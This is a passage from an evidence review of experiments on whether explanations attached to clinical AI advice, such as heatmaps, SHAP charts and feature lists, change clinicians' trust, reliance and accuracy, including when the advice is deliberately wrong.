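The trade-off is probably sharpest for images. The brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself, so nobody can write a useful points score based on the pixels of a chest X-ray. Designers can make part of the process visible. MedicalPatchNet adds up separate scores for patches of the image, and prototype models compare the image with stored examples. Rudin cites prototype models as evidence that image models can be interpretable without losing much accuracy. But both designs use a neural network to identify what a patch contains or which images are alike, and a person can't follow that step.

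Developers of suicide risk models built on coded health records have little reason to assume that a black box will be much more accurate than a regression, and they can check by testing both on the same patients. For free text, a simple model may be substantially less accurate. Dividing the work may recover some of that accuracy. Velupillai and colleagues describe software that extracts symptoms and behaviours from clinical notes as structured data, which a readable formula could then combine with the rest of the record. A clinician still couldn't follow how the software had read the notes, but if it recorded a previous suicide attempt, she could open the note and check whether the patient had made one.

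## Do explanations change clinicians' decisions, or raise their trust?

A hospital expects the reasons on the screen to affect what clinicians do, whether it picks a readable formula or a black box with an explanation attached. The usual theory, which Nicolson and colleagues adopted as the hypothesis of their ultrasound study, is that explanations make clinicians trust a model more, so they rely on it more and their estimates improve. In most of the experiments below, the AI's advice alone changed clinicians' decisions considerably, and adding an explanation made little further difference. Explanations raised trust in some studies but not in others, and changes in trust often didn't match changes in behaviour.

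### What clinicians say they want

Clinicians' stated views are much more uniform than the experimental results. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care units and emergency departments, at a hospital group in Atlanta. Of these, 79% agreed that understanding an AI's outputs increases trust, and all 57 rated transparency as important or very important. Only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. While 75% would trust an AI's recommendation for a stable patient on a ward, only 44% would for a critically ill patient in intensive care.

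The 79% figure is weak evidence that explanations raise trust. The clinicians gave a general opinion about cause and effect, and 35 of the 57 had never used AI in clinical practice. Nobody compared their trust in a system with explanations to their trust in one without.

Clinicians' preferences about alerts can also conflict. Darla and colleagues showed 11 clinicians pairs of mock alerts about intravenous fluids. Seven preferred an alert with a thorough explanation and a link to the supporting study, but eight preferred an alert that didn't mention AI, even though omitting this makes an alert less transparent. The alerts in each pair differed in several ways, so it isn't clear which feature explains the clinicians' choices.

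Brown and colleagues in Chicago and Wisconsin showed 39 nurses and doctors real explanations of a real model's output. Each participant looked at five synthetic patients whom the model had rated as high-risk. For each patient, they saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual and a rule, and rated how much they agreed that each explanation had increased their trust in the prediction. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), the averages were 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules, all between neutral and "I agree somewhat".

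Participants also ranked the five features they thought best showed the patient was at risk, and could change the ranking after each explanation. On average, an explanation changed the rank of 0.68 features. Attributions had the largest effect of the three types, changing the rank of 0.81 features. So the explanations had some effect on how clinicians thought about a patient, but participants didn't make any treatment decisions. The study also had no condition without explanations. An expert had checked that all five patients looked high-risk, so participants had little reason to reject the model's output.

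Brown and colleagues recommend that developers prioritise feature attributions, which is reasonable given what clinicians prefer. They also claim that explanations can improve clinicians' decisions, but the study provides much less support for this because it didn't test the effect of explanations on decisions.

### Does an explanation change the decision?

The best evidence that an explanation can change decisions comes from *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025). The researchers recruited 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. For each written case, the doctors made a decision, saw an AI system's advice and decided again. The advice was either the result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, or the result with a SHAP chart and a clinical interpretation. There were six cases for each version, and the researchers varied the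 order of the versions to balance out practice effects.

| What the doctors saw | Weight of advice | Trust score | Usability score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | about 0.5 | about 26 | 60.3 |
| Result and SHAP | about 0.6 | about 29 | 68.5 |
| Result, SHAP and clinical interpretation | about 0.7 | about 31 | 72.7 |

The doctors followed the advice more with each addition, and they agreed more strongly that they would like to use the system frequently. Their average agreement on a five-point scale rose from 2.97 to 3.63 with SHAP and to 4.08 with the clinical interpretation.

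The effect on decisions varied between groups of doctors. The weight of advice rose from 0.34 to 0.73 among faculty doctors and from 0.51 to 0.73 among residents. In emergency departments it rose from 0.43 to 0.83. Among surgeons it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The study measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability. None of these shows whether the advice was ever wrong or whether the doctors' final decisions were good.

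It is also unclear what made the third version so persuasive. It added an interpretation in terms that doctors use to the second version, so its advantage could come from the extra information, the familiar language or the format. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) suggests that format matters a lot. Members of the public and medical students reported better understanding and more trust with a method called Occlusion-1 than with SHAP. But when the researchers separated content from format, the only remaining difference was between Occlusion-1 written as text and SHAP drawn as a chart. People seemed to be responding mainly to the text. If so, a hospital could make an AI's advice more persuasive by adding a paragraph written by a person or a language model, whether or not the paragraph accurately explained how the AI produced the advice.

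Other experiments found that explanations didn't make advice more influential. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) had 86 intensive care doctors each review 16 cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on a computer. For each case, the doctor set doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Some cases showed only the patient's data. Others also showed what other doctors had prescribed, an AI's suggested doses, or those doses with a list of the features that mattered most to the AI's suggestion.

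The AI's suggestion alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors without advice prescribed for the same patients. With an explanation, the shift was 85 millilitres. The vasopressor dose shifted by the same amount with or without an explanation. The doctors took 79 seconds per case with the suggestion alone and 83 seconds with the explanation, a difference that could be due to chance, so they probably didn't study the explanations for long.

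Nagendran and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The plain suggestion may already have changed the doctors' decisions as much as they were willing to change them, or a simple list of features may not have been persuasive. Some participants said the listed features made no physiological sense to them. Brown, Benhamou and colleagues had the same worry about surprising reasons for a suicide flag.

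The third experiment, on triage, used fake explanations. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023), 32 doctors in Vienna reviewed the records of 59 critically ill patients and estimated each one's chance of survival if admitted to intensive care. They then saw an estimate presented as an AI's and could revise their own. The study used two supposed AI systems, which displayed the same predetermined estimate for each patient, although the doctors believed the systems were independent. Only one system gave an explanation, a graphic of supposedly influential factors, some real and some invented, with randomly generated values.

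The median weight of advice was 0.35 without the graphic and 0.31 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. In 30% of cases the doctors didn't change their estimate, and when they did, they typically moved about halfway to the AI's figure. Adding a display that looked like an explanation wasn't enough to make these doctors follow the advice more. Some doctors questioned the factors the graphic listed, and because the graphic was random, it wasn't a fair test of what a good explanation could do.

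The AI's advice itself clearly influenced decisions in all three experiments and in the ultrasound study. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* found the same in a physical simulation of an intensive care unit, where doctors changed their prescription in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. A hospital that installs a model without explanations should therefore still expect it to change what clinicians do.

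### When trust and behaviour come apart

In February 2023, at least seven months after the last session of the triage experiment, Laxar and colleagues asked the doctors how much they had trusted each system. Those who remembered gave the unexplained system a median trust rating of 4 out of 10 and the explained one 7. Yet they had followed the explained system no more than the other, and its explanation was partly random.

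These ratings are weaker evidence than ones collected on the day. After so long, a doctor might have forgotten how she felt and reasoned that a system with an explanation must have been more trustworthy. Her rating would then reflect a belief about explanations in general, much like the answers to Darla and colleagues' survey.

Surgeons in the blood-product study showed a similar gap between trust and decisions. Their trust scores rose from 25 to 29 with SHAP and to 31 with the clinical interpretation, about as much as other doctors' scores did, but the explanations had no clear effect on their decisions. The surgeons were a small group, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, judging by trust scores alone, the explanations would have seemed to work as well for surgeons as for other doctors.

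In the ultrasound study the clinicians became more confident in their own estimates, but didn't trust the model more. On a five-point scale, their confidence rose from 3.18 without the model to 3.33 with its predictions and 3.39 with explanations. Their average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.30 with predictions alone to 3.00 with explanations, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.50 to 3.10. Neither change in trust was statistically significant. The clinicians' agreement that they were willing to use such a model in practice fell from 4.30 before the study to 3.50 after it, even though the model had made their estimates much more accurate.

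Trust was still related to behaviour in the triage experiment. Doctors who said at the end of the session that they trusted the software more had also followed it more, with a correlation of 0.56. So doctors who trust a system more can also rely on it more, even when an explanation raises trust ratings without increasing reliance. Some doctors may be more open to computer advice than others, whatever the software shows them.

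Doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness are also an uncertain guide to its effect on their decisions. Nagendran and colleagues asked the intensive care doctors to rate the explanations' usefulness from 1 to 5. The averages were low, about 2.2 for doctors in training and 2.0 for consultants, and the ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor followed the explained suggestions. Nagendran and colleagues therefore doubt that researchers should use such ratings to evaluate explanations.

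Nicolson and colleagues found the opposite. Clinicians who rated the explanations as helpful tended to be those whose estimates improved when they saw them (a correlation of 0.74). But Nagendran and colleagues compared the ratings with whether doctors followed the advice, while Nicolson and colleagues compared them with whether clinicians became more accurate. Nicolson and colleagues' ultrasound study also had only ten participants, so a few people could have produced much of the correlation. A hospital couldn't have used the ratings to decide who should get explanations, because clinicians gave them only after using the explanations. Nothing the researchers asked beforehand, including age, experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit.

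### Are the decisions any better?

Only some of these studies can show whether explanations improved decisions, because researchers need to know the right answer to score a decision. The main strength of the ultrasound study is that clinicians' estimates can be compared with the fetus's actual age. Prescriptions for sepsis can't be scored this way because there is no agreed right dose.

Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar each estimated the age of the pregnancy from 65 images of fetal heads. They did this three times, at least a day apart, once without help, once with an AI model's predictions, and once with both its predictions and explanations. The model compared parts of each image with parts of earlier images, and its explanations used heatmaps to show the matching parts. The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the predictions, and to 14.3 when explanations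 were added. The large improvement with predictions is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the small further improvement with explanations could be.

Nicolson and colleagues list how much each participant's error changed. Those ten figures give a 95% confidence interval for the average effect that runs from a reduction in error of about 4.5 days to an increase of 1.7 days. The non-significant result is therefore compatible with explanations being quite useful, useless or slightly harmful for the average clinician.

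Individual responses also varied widely around the average. Six of the ten participants were more accurate with explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four were less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. One participant's estimates agreed with the model's two-week range 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% of the time afterwards. Another participant's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their estimates became 4.4 days less accurate. That participant said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its predictions.

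It was a mistake for the clinicians to lose interest in the model, because its average error was only 9.4 days. Even with explanations, their average error was about five days larger than the model's. When they misjudged whether to rely on the model, they were more than twice as likely to ignore an estimate better than their own as to follow a worse one. Their reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images when they saw only predictions and 69.2% when they also saw explanations, a difference that could again be due to chance.

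The task was unfamiliar to the sonographers, who normally work out the age of a pregnancy by measuring parts of the fetus and using a growth chart. None had trained to judge it by eye. On a task they knew well, they might have needed the model less and been better able to criticise its explanations.

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, also compared decisions with the right answers. They asked 23 doctors, nurses and other health professionals whether to admit to hospital each of ten invented patients who had both cancer and COVID-19. The participants had help from a model that predicted how severe the COVID-19 would be. For the first five patients, they saw only the model's score and recommendation. For the other five, they also saw a SHAP chart and a plot showing where the patient stood among earlier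 patients.

Before the cases, 87% of the participants had said they were interested in which features contributed to a recommendation. But the explanations did not significantly change their trust in the model, their satisfaction with it or their understanding of it. When the model came with explanations, 26% found it more helpful for making safe decisions and 26% found it less helpful. The explanations left 35% feeling less reassured by the model and 22% feeling more reassured.

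The explanations may have affected how carefully people thought. When participants agreed with the model, they took a median of 48 seconds per case without explanations and 38 with them. When they disagreed, the medians were 61 seconds without and 84 with, though this second difference could be due to chance. Wysocki and colleagues suggest that explanations make clinicians accept advice more quickly when it confirms what they already think, and think more carefully about advice that doesn't.

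But the cases with explanations always came last, so practice or boredom could also have made people faster. In the triage experiment, which mixed explained and unexplained advice at random, doctors spent 198 seconds on the first patient and 152 on the last. Wysocki and colleagues' participants weren't supervised, and nine of the 23 finished a questionnaire meant to take half an hour in under 15 minutes.

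The model's advice was deliberately wrong for two of the ten patients. Of the 23 participants, 15 followed the wrong advice when it came without an explanation, and 11 did when it came with one. These were different patients, one in each half of the study, so the explanation may not have caused the difference.

A much larger experiment scored decisions but varied the style of the advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, asked 228 American critical care physicians to make six complex treatment decisions with one of three types of advice, designed to leave different amounts of room for their own reasoning. The AI was often wrong in these cases, and always following it would have led to the best treatment only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who got simple recommendations chose the best treatment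 in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 42.9% for those who got a less prescriptive type of advice, which gave them material for their own reasoning without telling them what to do.

### What the reviews count

Scoping reviews map all the research on a question, and two from 2026 cover many more studies. Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that tested how explanations affect clinicians' performance with an AI. Performance improved in five, didn't change in six and got worse in two. Ten studies tested the effect on trust and similar attitudes, which rose in four, fell in three and didn't change in three. In their abstract, Jackson and colleagues write that explainable AI increased clinicians' trust, which is more definite than this count supports.

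Some studies measured both trust and performance, and their results don't suggest that the two rise and fall together. Among the four studies in which explanations raised trust, performance improved in one, got worse in another and didn't change in a third. In one of the three studies in which trust fell, performance improved.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) covers 140 studies, and its findings appear more positive. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, 28 reported increased trust, confidence or willingness to use the system. But these figures can't show what explanations add, because they are about working with AI in general and include systems that give no explanation. An increase may also reflect the AI's accuracy, the training that came with it or the novelty of using it.

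Only 11 of the 57 studies found that clinicians' trust was well matched to the AI's competence, so that they relied on it more when it was right. That count may be too high. Only six studies measured the match directly, so the reviewers must have classed at least five of the 11 on other evidence. Three of the 11 also reported some over-reliance or a similar bias. To measure trust, 41 of the 57 studies used questionnaires and 17 observed behaviour. Strong and colleagues say the literature can't establish how far clinicians' stated trust differs from their actual reliance.

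The review also considers explanations and displays of uncertainty together, which featured in 53 studies. In 38 of these, the displays made the AI easier to interpret and improved diagnostic accuracy. In 22, the format mattered, and some styles took more mental effort or led clinicians to rely on the AI too much. The two groups overlap, so one study could report a benefit from one format and harm from another.

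The two reviews differ partly because they included different studies. Jackson and colleagues included only studies that had at least 30 participants and tested the effect of a factor, such as an explanation. Strong and colleagues' 140 studies included 54 interviews, surveys and other studies that did not compare clinicians working alone with clinicians using AI. Jackson and colleagues' counts are therefore the better guide to the effects of explanations, although they cover far fewer studies.

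### Why the results differ

The five experiments that compared advice with and without explanations gave different answers partly because they measured different things:

| Experiment | Clinicians | Did explanations make the advice more influential? | Did they raise trust? | Did the researchers score decisions as right or wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* | 63 | Yes | Yes | No |
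| Nagendran and colleagues | 86 | No | Not compared | No |
| Laxar and colleagues | 32 | No | Yes, as recalled months later | No |
| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 | No clear change | No clear change | Yes |
| Wysocki and colleagues | 23 | Unclear | No clear change | Yes |

Explanations raised trust in two experiments, but neither scored the decisions. The two experiments that did score decisions found no clear change in trust, but they were the two smallest and might have missed a real change.

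The explanations also differed widely. One study added a clinical interpretation to a SHAP chart, another listed a few features, a third showed random values, and a fourth used image comparisons that were new to all the participants. These are unlikely to all have the same effect. The blood-product study suggests that an explanation has more influence when someone has translated it into clinical terms, but no other experiment here tested that.

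Small samples make these findings harder to interpret. When Jackson and colleagues checked full papers for their review, they excluded 222 for having too few participants, the most common reason for exclusion at that stage. They would have excluded the ultrasound study and Wysocki and colleagues' study for the same reason. Brown and colleagues describe their 39 participants as one of the largest groups of clinicians in a study of this kind. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, which compared SHAP with two alternatives, had ten clinicians, only two of whom volunteered to talk through their reasoning aloud.

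A study needs more clinicians, not just more cases per clinician, to show how clinicians in general respond to explanations. The 32 doctors in the triage experiment made 1,888 assessments, which is plenty for estimating how those 32 behave. But if doctors respond to explanations as differently as the ten participants in the ultrasound study did, replacing three or four of the 32 could change the average.

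The results also depend on how often the AI was wrong. As in the 100-case example at the start, a clinician who simply accepts more advice will tend to do better if the AI is usually right. If the AI is often wrong, lower trust can be a good sign. Jackson and colleagues found three studies in which explanations reduced trust. In two of them, clinicians saw explanations of incorrect advice and were right to trust it less.

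## Do explanations help clinicians notice when the AI is wrong?

Those two studies found lower trust in wrong advice, which is one of the effects explanations are meant to have. But a clinician can trust advice less and still follow it. Four experiments, each with more than 200 clinicians, scored the clinicians' final diagnoses or prescriptions. Three of the experiments included wrong advice, and in those, explanations did little to help clinicians catch the errors.

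### A model that took old age for pneumonia

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran the most direct test, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. The clinicians worked online through cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly can't supply the body with enough oxygen. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely each of three conditions was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

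Two cases served as a baseline without AI. Another six included ratings from an AI model, which was reasonably accurate in three cases and which the team had deliberately trained to be biased in the other three. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Another tended to identify heart failure in overweight patients, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

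The heatmaps should have shown clinicians which models were biased. For a patient with pneumonia, the sound model's heatmap highlighted a relevant part of the lung. The age-biased model's heatmap highlighted bones, which lose density with age, and the weight-biased model's highlighted body fat. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows the X-ray of a patient who didn't have pneumonia. The highlighted areas were outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

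| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | Baseline (its own interval is 68.3% to 77.8%) |
| Sound predictions | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Sound predictions and heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased predictions | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased predictions and heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

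The heatmaps recovered a little over 2 of the 11.3 points of accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased predictions. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat or done slight harm. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. When the predictions were sound, the heatmaps added 1.5 points to clinicians' accuracy, which could also be due to chance.

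The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, reported that most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that the biased models mainly led clinicians to diagnose conditions that the patients didn't have. Most errors in suicide risk flags are also false positives.

These heatmaps seem to have represented the model well, despite the usual complaint that heatmaps may not. The team had trained the model to recognise age, and the heatmap highlighted signs of age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the fault to be obvious and had expected clinicians to notice it and disregard the predictions. An explanation can therefore accurately reveal a serious fault in a model without protecting the patient.

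The experiment was an online survey, and its participants were younger than average for their profession. They also weren't radiologists, who might have found the heatmaps more useful. But the clinicians who treat a patient often have to decide for themselves what to do with an AI's output, so their difficulty matters in practice.

### Wrong advice about antidepressants

An earlier experiment is closer to suicide prevention, because nearly nine in ten of its participants were psychiatrists and some of its explanations resembled a list of risk factors. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) asked 220 American clinicians to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. For each patient, five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants as poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1). A participant's score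 was the rating of the drug they chose.

Each participant saw five cases without a recommendation and 12 with one. The researchers scripted the recommendations and made one in three wrong by topping a list of five drugs with one the specialists had rated as poor. The other four drugs were reasonable, so a participant who spotted the mistake could choose a good alternative from the same list. The researchers told participants that each recommendation came from a different model, to stop them from forming an overall view of the AI's accuracy.

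Each recommendation came with one of three explanations or none. The first was a placebo, a sentence that cited only the patient's diagnostic codes as the basis for the recommendation. The second was a list of four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction. The third gave prescribing rules of thumb written by two specialists, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. Clinicians scored 0.357 on average when they received no recommendation.

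| Explanation | Average score with a correct recommendation | Average score with a wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature list | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong advice with a feature list was the only combination that clearly lowered scores below the baseline (0.262, compared with 0.357). But scores for wrong advice with no explanation were also low (0.298), and the difference between the two could be due to chance. This comparison therefore can't establish Jacobs and colleagues' claim that explanations can make over-reliance worse. It does show that a feature list failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice.

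The clinicians showed little sign of knowing when the AI had misled them. On a five-point scale, their confidence in their choices averaged 3.67 without recommendations, 3.65 with correct ones and 3.62 with wrong ones. They rated wrong recommendations slightly less helpful than correct ones (3.40 against 3.52). The type of explanation made no clear difference to these ratings, so asking the clinicians which explanation they found helpful wouldn't have identified the feature list as a problem.

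Besides over-relying on wrong advice, clinicians mostly didn't follow correct advice, so they gained little from it. Those who saw the recommendations averaged 0.356, almost exactly what they scored without them, while always following the top recommendation would have scored 0.667. The explanations didn't clearly make clinicians more likely to follow correct advice either.

Some of the answers may have been careless. The researchers recruited participants through social media over two days and paid each of them $20. Without AI, participants scored lower on average than they would have by choosing a fair drug every time. The 45 participants who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, about as often as if they had picked at random from the 24 drugs. Careless answers tend to make the differences between conditions look smaller,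 so wrong advice may do more harm than the scores suggest.

### Arrows, boxes and typical examples on X-rays

A study in which the AI is never wrong can make explanations look better than they are. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, tested 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have much less training in doing so. Each doctor reviewed eight X-rays with a correct suggested diagnosis, and half of the X-rays also had arrows pointing to the area that the diagnosis was based on. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologists. The radiologists' gain of 3.4 points could have been due to chance.

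All the suggested diagnoses were correct, and the researchers scored doctors as accurate if they agreed with the suggestion. Arrows that made doctors agree with any suggestion, right or wrong, would therefore have produced the same gain in accuracy. This is a concern because doctors in Gaube and colleagues' previous experiment had often failed to reject wrong advice about the same X-rays. The researchers used only correct advice this time to test an ideal case, and because a mistake among so few cases might have led participants to dismiss the adviser altogether.

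Drew Prinster and colleagues used X-rays and advice from that previous experiment, including the wrong advice, in a 2024 experiment with 220 doctors, 132 of them radiologists. For each doctor, the simulated AI was right about six X-rays and wrong about two. Part of the experiment compared two kinds of explanation. Some doctors saw a local explanation, a box drawn around the part of the patient's X-ray that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found the patient's image similar to it. The researchers called this a global explanation, meant to show how the AI works in general.

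| | Correct diagnoses with boxes | Correct diagnoses with typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| All readings | 75.7% | 70.7% |

Doctors were clearly more accurate with boxes when the AI was right. When it was wrong, accuracy didn't measurably differ between the two kinds of explanation, but with only 429 such readings, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Overall accuracy, calculated from the study's counts, was five points higher with boxes because the AI was right about three-quarters of the time. As with explanation A in the 100-case example, accuracy rose without any sign that doctors had become better at rejecting wrong advice.

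One X-ray in the set was normal. When the AI correctly called it normal, 66 of the 70 doctors in the box group agreed. When the AI reported pneumonia, only 6 of 28 doctors in that group called the X-ray normal, compared with 11 of 28 in the typical-example group. The numbers are too small to compare boxes with examples, but the AI's advice almost certainly changed how doctors read the same image.

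The doctors spent about 19 seconds on the advice with boxes and 23 with typical examples, whether the AI was right or wrong. Prinster and colleagues combined this time with how closely each doctor's final diagnosis matched the advice to get a measure they called "simple trust", although by this report's definitions it measures reliance. Boxes made doctors agree with the advice faster, by about as much when the advice was wrong as when it was right. Yet the type of explanation made no clear difference to how useful the doctors found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses.

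Every doctor in this experiment saw an explanation, so it can't show whether boxes are better or worse than a diagnosis with no explanation. It does show that the choice of explanation can change how quickly doctors accept advice, without the doctors noticing the change.

### A good reason for a wrong answer

People often treat a sensible reason as a sign that the answer is right. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of explanations for medical images, scored the explanations for correctness separately from the AI's advice. Explanations helped when both were right or both were wrong. A correct explanation for wrong advice misled people into agreeing with the AI, and people also did worse when the advice was right but its explanation contained many errors.

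A false suicide risk flag can also come with a correct explanation, because the patient may have every risk factor it lists. A careful clinician who confirms these factors in the record has checked the model's inputs, but she can easily feel that she has checked its prediction.

Clinicians can't expect a wrong prediction to come with an unusual explanation. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a guide to evaluating explanations of clinical AI, warns that the main contributors to correct and incorrect predictions may overlap. It suggests comparing the averages and spread of those contributors across many correct and incorrect predictions, which a clinician looking at one patient's prediction can't do.

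The mere presence of an explanation doesn't seem to be enough to mislead people. In the antidepressant experiment, the placebo sentence didn't lower scores for wrong recommendations, and in the Vienna triage experiment, a graphic of random values didn't make doctors follow the AI more. People apparently need to find something in the explanation that makes sense to them, and designers try to make explanations plausible in this way.

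Jabbour's results are harder to explain this way. A bright patch on a collarbone isn't a plausible reason to diagnose pneumonia. Clinicians may have ignored the heatmap or not known what it meant. To use it, they had to realise that the model was relying on bones, that bones reveal age, and that the model might be basing its output on the patient's age instead of the lungs. Jabbour said in the university's account that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. Her experiment didn't record which of these steps clinicians missed.

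### Where the model looked and whether it was right

A heatmap or box shows only a location, so even a doctor who understands it perfectly may learn little about whether the diagnosis is right. In Prinster's experiment, a box could help when the AI was right by showing a doctor a small abnormality she had missed. When the AI was wrong, the box directed her to the wrong place or illustrated a wrong interpretation.

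A study of neurosurgeons suggests that showing them location with a heatmap adds little once they have the AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, reports that 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and then with heatmaps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with predictions, and to 88.5% with heatmaps, though the second gain could be due to chance. The study is one of only eight the review found with a low risk of bias. But the figures combine all the scans, so heatmaps could have helped with some of the AI's mistakes and hurt with others.

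### The time it takes to check

Checking an AI's reasons takes time that clinicians often don't have. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, measured this with eight professionals who score sleep recordings. Each marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in about 12 hours of recordings. They worked alone, with a black-box AI, or with a version that gave explanations. They saw the AI's suggestions either from the start or only afterwards, as a check on their finished work.

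Explanations made the scoring take longer, and so did checking afterwards instead of having help from the start. Most participants preferred help from the start, although checking afterwards gave more accurate counts of arousals. A clinic under pressure would probably choose help from the start too, because it is faster.

This is only indirect evidence that lack of time causes over-reliance, because none of these experiments gave some clinicians more time than others and compared how many errors they caught. The intensive care doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' experiment spent little or no extra time on explanations, but they may have lacked interest rather than time. In Prinster's experiment, doctors who saw boxes could have spent longer on the advice but chose not to.

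### Does expertise protect clinicians?

A person who can't read an X-ray well is unlikely to find a mistake in an AI's reading of it, with or without an arrow. Doctors in Prinster's study rated the usefulness of each piece of advice from −4 to +4. Radiologists rated correct advice 1.23 points higher than wrong advice, compared with only 0.39 points for the other doctors. So the radiologists were better at sensing which advice was good, although these ratings don't show how many wrong diagnoses they rejected.

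The type of doctor also affected when boxes were useful. When the AI's advice was correct, boxes helped the non-specialists more than typical examples did only if the AI reported high confidence, and helped the radiologists more only if it reported low confidence. Prinster and colleagues suggest that high confidence combined with a clear box especially swayed the non-specialists, while radiologists were especially sceptical when the AI reported low confidence and offered only a typical example. This interpretation is reasonable, but the researchers didn't ask the doctors to explain their decisions.

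Gaube and colleagues' title implies that non-specialists benefit more from explanations than specialists do, but their results don't establish this. The non-specialists' gain of 5.7 points was statistically significant and the radiologists' gain of 3.4 points was not, but that is not evidence that the two gains differ. Radiologists were also right so often without arrows that they had little room to improve. Non-specialists given AI advice with arrows reached 86.8%, close to the 88.0% that radiologists reached when the same advice had no arrows and was attributed to a human radiologist. That could be valuable in a hospital with no radiologist on duty at night, provided the AI is right. If it is wrong, nobody better qualified would be there to correct it.

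Less experienced doctors do not always gain more, either. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, ten lung cancer specialists and ten other doctors predicted whether treatment would keep patients' cancer under control, first on their own and then with a model's output and a SHAP explanation. The specialists' sensitivity rose from 0.68 to 0.83 and the others' from 0.77 to 0.90, while specificity fell slightly for the whole group. The doctors received the model's prediction and the explanation together, so the gains may have come entirely from the prediction.

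Psychiatric expertise didn't prevent the errors in the antidepressant experiment, even though most participants prescribed these drugs in their work. Expertise may offer even less protection in suicide prevention, because psychiatrists have no equivalent of the lung image that a radiologist can recheck to see that the AI is wrong.

### Were the explanations too crude?

Defenders of explainable AI can reasonably object that these experiments tested poor explanations on people who hadn't learned to read them. Afroogh and colleagues cite an analysis of 34 explainable systems, published between 2019 and 2021, which found that most offered shallow explanations and few let users interact with them. If a clinician could have the age-biased model rate the same patient as a 50-year-old, she would see the pneumonia rating fall, without having to work out what a bright collarbone on a heatmap meant.

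Kraft and colleagues provide the best evidence in favour of explanations. Their system showed the AI's confidence at each moment, its threshold for marking an arousal, and which signals had influenced it. When the sleep scorers used this version to check finished work, their accuracy in marking individual arousals was typically about 30% better than with the black-box version. Seven of the eight scorers said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

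But eight people is a very small sample, and the confidence display may have helped more than the feature attributions did. The researchers also judged the scorers against the same clinical standard used to train the AI, so a scorer who followed the AI more closely would tend to do better whether or not she caught its mistakes. They built a second standard from the consensus of several scorers, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because both standards can reflect the same scoring habits.

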